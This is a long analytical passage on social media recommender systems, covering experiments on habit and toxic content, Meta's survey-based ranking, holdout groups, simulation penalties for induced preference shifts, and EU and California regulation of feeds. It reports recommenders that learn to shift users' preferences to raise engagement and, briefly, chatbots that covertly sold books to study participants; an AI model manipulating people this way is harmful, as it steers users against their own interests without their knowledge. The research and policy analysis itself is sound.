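Participants understood their habits fairly well, and correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They noticed this effect and judged it by their own standards, but hardly acted on it. According to the model, people who took full account of habit would have cut down as soon as they heard about the coming payments. The actual reduction was only 12% of what the model predicted, and may have been zero.

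Such people are dissatisfied customers who want to use the product less, but don't necessarily want to close their accounts. Judging by this experiment, a platform that gave them effective limits would lose about 16% of the time they spend on it. Most built-in tools, including Apple's and Google's, let people override a limit immediately. Other developers have built apps such as One Sec, which makes people wait before opening a tempting app.

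### What a cleaner feed costs

A platform that removes hostile posts may get fewer visits, even though people say they don't want such posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this on 742 desktop users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks in 2022, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments for about half of the participants. It hid anything that software predicted more than 30% of readers would call toxic, about 7% of what these participants would otherwise have seen.

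Participants spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 7% less time on YouTube. Their time on Twitter didn't change significantly, though they saw 6% fewer advertisements there. Their own posts also became less toxic, which benefits other users but doesn't directly earn the platform money.

The estimates for the three platforms add up to about 2.3 fewer minutes a day spent on them. People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform may therefore lose some of its users' time to other platforms if it is the only one to clean up its feed.

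The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether this extra engagement reflected what people wanted. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid for another task that involved reading similar posts. There was some evidence that people asked for more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones, which suggests that they disliked the hateful ones. Swearing made no difference. People may open a hateful argument out of curiosity and wish they hadn't come across it.

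Hiding toxic posts can make people feel worse. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Those whose feeds hid toxic posts felt lonelier, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that people often learn from toxic posts what their friends and political allies are arguing about. If people visit a platform less after it hides these posts, the drop in visits alone doesn't show whether they have escaped a temptation or lost touch with their friends.

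*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. When the company demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad, objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but visits didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

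A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The stronger version might also have done better over a longer period, as the reduction in notifications did. Because the survey asked about posts' effect on the world, some people may have given bad ratings to posts they enjoyed. Still, Facebook let users' answers affect the ranking only to the extent that this didn't reduce visits.

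Less divisive rankings may not always involve this sacrifice. Stray and colleagues concluded that theirs didn't reduce engagement.

### When competition helps and when it makes matters worse

A bad product loses out to competitors only once people realise it is bad. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi et al., 2025) models a platform that offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products have "glossiness", features that make them seem better than they are. As Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation* explains, the platform can learn which products are glossy from the experience of similar users, so it knows something the user does not.

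Whether a platform loses by offering a glossy product depends on how long the gloss lasts. In an invented example, a platform can offer someone a good game that earns it $2 a week or a glossy one that earns it $3 a week until the gloss wears off and the player quits for good. The good game earns $104 in a year. The glossy game earns only $12 if its gloss lasts four weeks, so the platform will offer the good one. If the gloss lasts 40 weeks, the glossy game earns $120, and the platform will offer it instead. In the researchers' model, better data help users when glossiness is short-lived and can harm them when it is long-lived. Offering more products also lets the platform manipulate people more, because it has more glossy, low-quality ones to choose from.

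Google's search advertisements could mislead people only briefly, because people could judge the page as soon as they clicked. But if a feed changes what its users want, its misleading appeal may never fade.

A rival might gain more by copying the manipulation than by telling users that they are getting a poor product. *Addictive Platforms* (Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim, 2023) models firms that can make a service more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but makes people want to spend more time on it once they have joined. When attention is scarce, more competition can leave users worse off, because each platform becomes more addictive to take time from the others. A platform without rivals has less reason to do this. The model also suggests that platforms able to charge for their services may make them less addictive, since people will pay more for something that benefits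 them.

An addictive rival can sometimes have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a competitor of Instagram that switches to extremely addictive content. People then spend longer in each session on the competitor, but the content puts them off and they start fewer sessions. In this model, Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements, and may even end up with more use than before.

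Competition is therefore most likely to help when people can quickly recognise a bad product and have to choose one product over another. It is most likely to make matters worse when people already use several products and the firms are competing for more of their time. Social media is closer to the second case. Among the hundreds of users in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, only six had TikTok alone and 17 had Instagram alone. Most of the students could therefore move their time from one platform to the other without closing an account.

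### What users gain, and when they leave

The optimists can reply that people use these products because they get a lot out of them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform provides between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone can spend an hour too long on Instagram each day and still be better off with it than without it.

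This is a strong reply to the claim that overuse proves a product worthless. It is weaker against the evidence from the students, because researchers usually estimate consumer surplus by asking how much people would have to be paid to quit a product while others stay on it. By that method, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user in the student sample, who would also have paid $24 for everyone to be without it. The sample is too narrow to produce a national figure, but it shows that a large surplus on the usual measure needn't mean people are glad the product exists.

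Departures can hurt a platform even if no rival is ready to take its users. The people who deactivated Facebook for the experiment before the 2020 election had been spending 43 minutes a day there, and they moved only about a quarter of that time, or 11 minutes, to other social media and news apps, according to Nieman Lab (2024). People who leave for a product they prefer may behave differently.

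Digg, a website where people voted on links, lost many of its users after it changed how it chose which links to show. In August 2010 it released a redesign that gave publishers more prominence and removed the "bury" button, which let users vote links down. Users protested by filling the front page with links to Reddit, a rival, and many moved there. Digg brought the button back but never recovered, and in 2012 it sold its name and website for a reported $500,000.

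Digg's users, like ChatGPT's, faced a sudden change that was easy to notice. Reddit offered much the same service, and people who came to Digg for links had less to lose by leaving than students whose friends are all on Instagram.

A platform can suffer lasting damage even when only a few users leave. In the model of *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), the users who care most about quality also help to maintain it, so when they leave, the platform becomes less attractive to everyone else. A firm therefore has good reason to worry about a small group of dissatisfied users.

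When dissatisfied users leave a platform, its survey scores can rise even if its feed is no better. Suppose 70 users rate a feed four out of five and 30 rate it two, for an average of 3.4. If half of the dissatisfied users leave and nobody else changes their rating, the average rises to about 3.6.

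## Designing recommenders that do not rely on users noticing

A firm's average user satisfaction can rise because unhappy users have left. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the firm can pick a random group of users in January, for example, and still count all of them in December, so that those who quit lower the group's result. Some researchers and designers think better measurement of this kind could make user feedback work. They accept that people seldom notice how a feed affects them, so they want firms to ask users better questions and to measure the feed's influence themselves.

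### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

Platforms already rank by more than engagement. At the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants agreed that most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for instance by how informative or spammy it is. They generally believed that many of these scores keep people on a platform longer. A quality score doesn't require users to notice anything, but someone at the company has to decide what counts as quality. Some platforms partly avoid that decision by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that content with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than content that engaged only like-minded people.

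Surveys leave the judgement to users. A platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which posts, so the answers represent ordinary users better than taps on buttons such as "not interested", which only a few percent of people use on most platforms. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. Several workshop participants found it hard to get any answer except four or five out of five, and "worth your time" was an easy standard for posts to meet. YouTube once offered viewers one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". A firm can also choose a question based on the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

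Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company uses a small number of survey answers to help rank every video it might show. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video they have just seen matches their interests, and reduces the ratings to yes or no. Its main ranking model already predicts how each viewer will react to each video. A second, much smaller model learns which combinations of those predictions are associated with a yes, so it can estimate how people who have never seen the survey would answer. Facebook modestly boosts videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones.

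The estimates are still rough. When the model classes a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agree in surveys 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the rule it replaced. Even so, in A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure.

*Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions shown after a video. The questions were whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question drew more than 58,000 answers across 18 countries, and the researchers gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. They then tested whether the answers helped predict if a viewer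 would return the next day. Without any survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while answers to the other two made no significant difference.

The researchers therefore changed the ranking to use the question about returning. A model estimates the probability that a viewer would answer it positively. A video with an estimate above 0.76 gets a fixed boost to its score, and one below 0.38 loses points in proportion to how far below it falls. Videos in between keep their score. In a 14-day test, "not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and the number of sessions per user rose by 0.03%.

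Choosing a question this way makes sense if the aim is to bring people back, but it is a poor way to find out whether a feed does them any good, because it excludes the question about whether the video was worth their time. Someone who can't stop watching late at night may truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term benefit to users.

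The dating app Hinge surveys users about how their dates went, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Because dates happen outside the app, a feed can't easily change the answers except by finding users better dates. Hinge also earns money from subscriptions, which gives it more reason to care about the answers than a firm that sells only advertising.

Surveys mainly help the recommender interpret what users want. They also make it easy for users to object, since answering takes one tap. Firms adopt surveys because they can raise satisfaction and engagement at the same time. But answers alone can't show whether the feed has changed users' tastes, so a firm also needs a comparison group.

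### Holding some users back

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a platform exempts from changes to its product. Suppose a platform makes 20 changes in a year, and each lowers satisfaction by 0.1%, too little for a short test to detect. The holdout group would end the year about 2% more satisfied than everyone else, a difference that a large platform could measure.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter. Small platforms have few users to spare for them. The institute also points out that short tests overstate the benefits of the winning changes, because a firm that releases its best performers will pick some that did well only by chance.

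In *Better Feeds* (2025), Moehring and colleagues propose that every platform start a new holdout group each year, made up of users whose feed design stays the same for at least 12 months. The platform would publish how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, what they said in surveys, and how they scored on measures of harm. It could still change the holdout group's feed if the change was meant only to prevent direct harm, such as by reducing suicidal thoughts. An independent auditor would check the experiment, because a platform could make its current feed look good by letting the holdout group's feed get worse, for example by no longer retraining the models behind it.

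Under the proposal, users don't need to notice the effect, because the firm looks for it on their behalf. Publication also gives the firm a reason to respond. A platform might voluntarily adopt holdouts to find changes that slowly drive people away, but it has less reason to look for harmful changes that keep people on the platform.

A yearly holdout would miss much of a recommender's influence on tastes, though. Both groups would have used the recommender before the experiment began, so the comparison would show only the effect of a year of changes. To measure the recommender's whole effect, a platform would have to give some new members a feed without personalisation from their first day. After a year it could offer both groups of new members the same posts and compare their choices, much as Google did with advertisements. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a similar comparison for preferences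 that nobody can observe directly. The new members without personalisation would probably use the platform less, so the experiment would be expensive for the firm.

Firms would also have to look beyond average behaviour. Northwestern University reports that ranking in the two-month Bluesky trial affected what people saw more reliably than what they did. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. They cite a YouTube project that tried to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than among users on average.

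*Better Feeds* also proposes that platforms publish the measures they use to judge the teams that build recommenders, because a team whose bonuses depend on engagement has little reason to look for evidence against its own feed. Platforms would disclose which quartile each signal's ranking weight falls into, but not the exact weights. Users could choose a feed designed for their long-term benefit, and minors would get it by default. A platform that didn't know what benefits minors in the long term would have to give them a feed without personalisation, which should encourage it to find out.

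### Testing a recommender on simulated users

A holdout detects influence only after it has happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating it before release. Their method has four steps:

1. **Learn how preferences move.** The firm has records of what it showed each person and what they chose. A neural network reads a record and estimates the person's current preferences. A "choice model" turns these into a probability of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.
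2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The recommender offers items to a simulated user, who picks one. The software adds this choice to the record, estimates the user's preferences again and repeats the process.
3. **Compare the result with a reference.** The researchers use two references. One is the preferences people start with. The other is the preferences they would develop if the feed were random, which stands in for having no recommender.
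4. **Penalise departures.** The firm trains the recommender to maximise a sum:

score = engagement + a × (value by starting preferences) + b × (value by random-feed preferences)

Here a and b set how much each reference counts. A recommender that makes people love things they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably when they held certain preferences. A recommender could therefore gain by moving users towards those preferences, which is the incentive Stuart Russell described. The table gives the results, with a and b both set to 1 for the penalised versions.

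| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but what people watched was worthless by the preferences they had started with. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Few firms would agree with Carroll and colleagues that this loss is slight. The loss is about 8% when compared with a recommender that looks only one step ahead, which is closer to what many platforms use now. Adding the penalty to the one-step recommender increased its engagement, but the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so this may not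 happen elsewhere.

These figures assume that the designers know exactly how users' preferences change, which no firm does. When the researchers trained the penalised planner using only the model learned from records, it did nearly as well with the simulated users. However, the learned model overestimated the total score of the unpenalised planner trained on it, putting it at 7.2 across the three columns when the true total was 3.4. It still ranked the penalised version higher, so it could help a firm choose between designs. But a firm that used it to decide whether a single design was safe would have underestimated the harm.

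The method also worked with a somewhat inaccurate choice model, and errors in predicting users' choices helped reveal the inaccuracy. Real people would be a much harder test. Their preferences may change because they have learned something about the world, whereas the simulated users' preferences depended only on what they liked and what they expected the feed to show them. The researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation was rewarded.

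Even with a perfect model of users, the firm would still have to choose which preferences to use as a reference. In the earlier example, a viewer's calm feed was worth 50 both by her starting preferences and by those she had at the time, while her angry feed was worth 40 and 76. Suppose that one in 20 of the platform's videos is angry. A random feed would slowly warm her to angry videos too, and by the preferences she would then have, the calm feed is still worth 50 and the angry feed 45. Adding the three scores gives the calm feed 150 and the angry feed 161, so the penalised recommender still chooses the angry feed. If the firm doubles the weight of both references (her starting preferences and those she would have after a random feed), the calm feed wins by 250 to 246. But if half the platform's videos are angry, a random feed makes her nearly as fond of them as the angry feed does, and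 the angry feed wins by about 299 to 250 even with the doubled weights. The outcome therefore depends on weights that the firm chooses and on a stock of videos that creators may have made to suit the existing recommender.

Users may be unable to notice a recommender's influence or to judge it by a standard that the recommender hasn't changed. Simulation could be used to do both. A firm might simulate its users to find out which designs will eventually drive them away, but it would have no commercial reason to add a penalty that lowers engagement.

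### Asking people how they are willing to change

Ashton and Franklin find the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising, but object to using a random feed to define the right kind. Some people welcome a change that a recommender causes, and causal analysis cannot identify them. The two propose that, before recommending something, the platform tell users how it is likely to change them and ask whether they are comfortable with that. Film classification similarly warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

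The platform could also show people what it has inferred about them, with examples from their history. If it has inferred from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals, they could say whether this fits their broader tastes. If it doesn't, the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly instead of a new interest.

Asking users about a change in their preferences before it happened would let them judge it by standards it had not yet affected. But no platform can say how one video will change one person, and users would soon dismiss a warning shown before every video out of habit. It seems more workable to ask occasionally about broad changes, such as whether someone would mind becoming keener on betting. The question needs care, because people can regret a taste without wanting to lose it. Someone may wish they didn't enjoy trashy films, for example, but still not want a platform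 to change that.

Asking for permission is a weak safeguard if the recommender has already shifted the user's meta-preferences. A football fan who says in January that he doesn't want to take up betting may say in December, after a year of watching tipsters' videos, that he doesn't mind. A platform could protect him by holding him to his first answer permanently, but it would then also overrule people who had changed their minds for good reasons. A reasonable compromise might be to wait a month before relaxing a limit, which would give him time to reverse a decision he made on one bad evening. The delay would help less if his preferences had shifted over a year.

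A firm might ask such questions to win users' trust, and the answers could stop it from recommending things that users later resent. But the firm would lose engagement whenever a user refused a change that would have kept them watching.

Vendrov and Nixon suggest a simpler way to ask users what they want. Once a month, the recommender would send users a summary of how they had divided their time between subjects such as politics, sport and education. Users would specify the division they wanted, and the recommender would steer towards it. This could help users notice slow changes, which are easier to see in monthly figures than in a feed. It also lets them choose when the next video isn't already playing, and their instructions are less ambiguous than clicks.

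Whether the football fan notices a change depends largely on the summary's categories. He may well object if it shows betting rising from 4% of his viewing in May to 15% in September, but he will see nothing unusual if it counts tipsters' videos as sport. Like Instagram's list of interests, the summary also leaves out tone. And if he enters his ideal division of viewing afresh each month, the share he gives to betting may rise with the share he watches. Showing him the division he chose a year ago would at least let him see that his ideal had changed.

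Vendrov and Nixon also imagine a recommender that lets users state long-term goals in plain language, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends. It would adjust its suggestions slightly, perhaps by showing more instructional videos or pointing out nearby social events. The platform would need to check whether people were reaching these goals, since someone can watch fitness videos without exercising. A business that charges users for a result has the best reason to build this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives LinkedIn as an example, because some of its users pay for help with their careers.

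Vendrov and Nixon warn that a system that can reduce anger can also be used to increase it, and that one able to serve people's long-term goals can become deeply involved in their lives. A partly successful system might also suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

### Letting somebody else rank the feed

A platform that doesn't want to adopt these designs may be unable to stop others from trying them. The browser extension that Stray and colleagues tested intercepted the 30 to 50 posts at the top of a person's feed, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order, with some posts added or removed. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* describes the similar tool that Piccardi and colleagues used to move hostile posts on X. The tool reorders a feed within seconds and doesn't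 need the company's cooperation. The team has released the code so that others can build their own rankings.

With such a tool, users could choose a ranking once instead of objecting to posts one by one. Whoever designs the ranking also needn't earn anything from users' attention. But somebody still has to look for slow effects, and Stray and colleagues found no effect of their rankings on participants' well-being.

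Averaged over the five rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. These changes are small, so a platform might be able to offer such rankings itself without losing much business. It may be less willing to let outsiders offer them, because it would lose control over what people see between the advertisements.

Extensions have practical limits too, even on desktop computers. An outside server has to receive a feed's contents to reorder it. People also have to keep using the extension, and of the 17,095 who installed it for the experiment, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

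Bluesky avoids some of these problems by letting outsiders build feeds for its users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes tools for designing and sharing feeds, such as Graze and SkyFeed. Graze also lets feed makers sell sponsored posts, which gives them a reason to attract followers. If a feed carries too many advertisements, its followers can drop it without leaving Bluesky.

Letting users choose among many competing feeds on the same network could make market feedback work much better. The students who felt trapped on TikTok and Instagram couldn't escape a bad feed without losing touch with everyone who stayed. With a choice of feeds, they could leave a bad one and keep their friends. But the makers of those feeds would also compete for attention, and users would choose between them based on the tastes they had by then. For example, a football fan who has come to enjoy betting could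 pick a feed run by a bookmaker.

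## What the law asks of users and what it asks of platforms

European law is meant to protect the kind of choice a football fan makes when picking a bookmaker's feed. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, entitles users to an explanation of how a feed ranks posts and, on the largest platforms, to a feed that isn't based on profiling them. These rights help only people who use them, but the DSA also requires the largest platforms to look for harm and reduce it, which could help users who haven't noticed the harm.

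### An explanation and an off switch

Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from the smallest firms, to set out "in plain and intelligible language, the main parameters used in their recommender systems". Platforms must say which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change them. This information can help people give a recommender clearer signals, but they can't learn from it how the feed has affected them.

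Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests, behaviour or other characteristics. The option doesn't have to be a chronological feed. TikTok announced in 2023 that its version would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

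The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people choose this option, so it is hard to know how much it matters. The closest evidence comes from the American experiment on X, where about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed. That feed was easy to reach, and presumably fewer people would use a setting deep in a menu. Article 38 also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default. By the time people switch it off, they may already follow accounts they found through it, which is why its effects on X seemed to last.

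### Duties that apply without a complaint

Article 34 requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. These risks include damage to elections and public debate, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". Independent auditors check each platform's compliance every year, and approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks.

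A change in what people want is not one of the listed risks. The football fan's betting could count if it threatened his well-being, but a new taste for tirades about celebrities probably wouldn't. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether a person's earlier or later self is the better judge, but it also doesn't cover many of the changes that worry critics of recommenders.

The platform also writes the first assessment of its own risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's report for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm people's well-being even when every video follows the platform's rules. It rated the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

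TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids showing too many similar videos on sensitive themes in a row. The report doesn't say how much repetition the software allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software deals with videos TikTok has no reason to remove. As Isola points out, removals therefore can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, which doesn't show whether the controls worked.

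Outside researchers could check such claims if they had the data. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Two months earlier, it had made preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### Three findings against TikTok and Meta

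In 2026 the Commission began applying the risk duties to the design of feeds. It issued three preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can contest before any final decision.

The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's addictive design. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations keep rewarding users with new content, which can put them in "autopilot mode". The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok could have examined these signs without waiting for complaints.

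The Commission also found the tools TikTok gives users inadequate, because people could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls took time and skill to set up. It therefore wants TikTok to change the product by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

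On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros.

The third finding, on 6 November, deals most directly with recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. The alleged harm comes from repetition, so a viewer may never see a video worth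 reporting.

According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when users repeatedly watch or like such videos, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This is a mistake because people can keep watching videos they don't want to be shown. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want, not on signals such as how long they watch.

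The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work. The software that varies the feed was ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, the button worked well for as long as their automated accounts kept pressing it. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outsiders can't tell whether its result matches theirs or is worse.

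TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" too, and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (quoted in Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). TikTok's defence is that users can correct their feeds, which the Commission disputes.

Relying on explicit requests would help someone who watches sad videos without wanting more of them, but it would help less once that person has come to want them, since they may ask for more.

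Martin also recalls Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in 2022. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg reported, Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Firms need control groups to detect slow harm, but this case is a strong argument for the exception in *Better Feeds*, which would let a platform give its control group the changes that prevent direct harm.

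### What a fine can do

None of the three findings appears to have become final. TikTok still had to respond formally to the latest one in mid-November, according to Dittmer. The Commission also has to consult a board of national regulators before deciding. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious and prolonged the breach was, as IT-Online explains. A case can also end in a settlement. TikTok closed a separate part of the investigation, about advertising, by making binding commitments in December 2025.

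The threat of a fine can give a firm a reason to fix a profitable harm, which market pressure fails to do. The strength of that reason depends partly on how quickly the regulator acts. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took about 32 months to reach the finding on rabbit holes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has a turnover of €100 billion and earns €2 billion a year in the EU from the disputed features. Over 32 months, those features would earn it about €5.3 billion, nearly as much as the maximum fine of €6 billion.

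The firm would have much more reason to comply after a final decision, because the DSA allows further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to, or up to €5 billion a year in this example. Dittmer, whose organisation Amnesty International has campaigned against TikTok's design, sees slow enforcement as the DSA's great weakness. The law starts from platforms' own reports, and regulators then have to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding standards that companies must prove they meet.

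### Why the ban on manipulative AI may not reach feeds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under certain conditions. The system must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

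The last condition, significant harm, excludes a lot. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots that covertly sold books to participants changed many people's choices, but buying one novel instead of another is not significant harm. A shop that used such a chatbot would probably not violate this ban, though it might break consumer law.

An ordinary feed also has trouble meeting the earlier conditions. A ranking model that predicts clicks may not use a "purposefully manipulative" technique. It is very hard to prove that a particular person would have decided differently without the feed, and experiments have found only small average effects.

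The Act's preamble makes the ban somewhat broader than it looks, because the provider of a system need not have intended the harm, and harm can build up over time. Under the preamble, however, common and legitimate commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves, which gives platforms an obvious defence. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It might apply to a feed that pushed betting on people in debt, but a regulator would still have to show material distortion and significant harm.

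### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stresses that the proposal is not yet law and that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU.

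Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The DSA already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that other EU laws regulate. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. It would clearly apply to a misleading menu or a hard-to-find button, but whether it would apply to a feed's choice of videos is less clear.

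In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome two clarifications that matter for free services. Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so keeping people scrolling could count as unfair even if they never bought anything. People could also count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only their age or disability, but the circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair their judgement. Someone whose tastes have drifted over a year would probably not qualify.

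Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let people turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing choices that annoy people until politicians blame the law and weaken it. Companies might also cite an off switch to defend features that would otherwise count as unlawful manipulation.

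The Commission's positions are hard to reconcile. In February it told TikTok that tools people could easily dismiss were not enough, and asked it to phase out infinite scroll. In November it proposed a law that companies could largely satisfy by offering a switch. This may be because the new law would cover thousands of smaller businesses, while the DSA's stricter duties cover only very large platforms. Even so, people who use an app on autopilot are unlikely to stop and look for a switch.

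### Stronger rules for children

The EU already requires more of platforms when their users are minors. Article 28 of the DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors' privacy, safety and security, and the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes a recommendation that minors' feedback should have a "lasting impact" on their feeds. A mute that stayed in effect through a bad evening would fit that description better than a button whose effect fades.

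A committee of the European Parliament wanted to go further and ban engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, of September 2026, is milder. Martin reports that it would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see, and that officials said this rule came directly from the TikTok investigation. Most large platforms may already comply, depending on how "solely" is interpreted, because they add surveys or quality scores to their rankings.

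The proposal is much stricter on access. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Children of 13 and 14 could use only limited accounts attached to a parent's, for up to an hour a day. This proposal also needs the agreement of the Parliament and member states.

### California and the mirror

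California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without verifiable parental consent. The law defines these as streams of content personalised from a user's past behaviour. By default, platforms must turn personalisation off for minors and limit their feed to an hour a day. By 2027, platforms must also assess whether each user is a minor.

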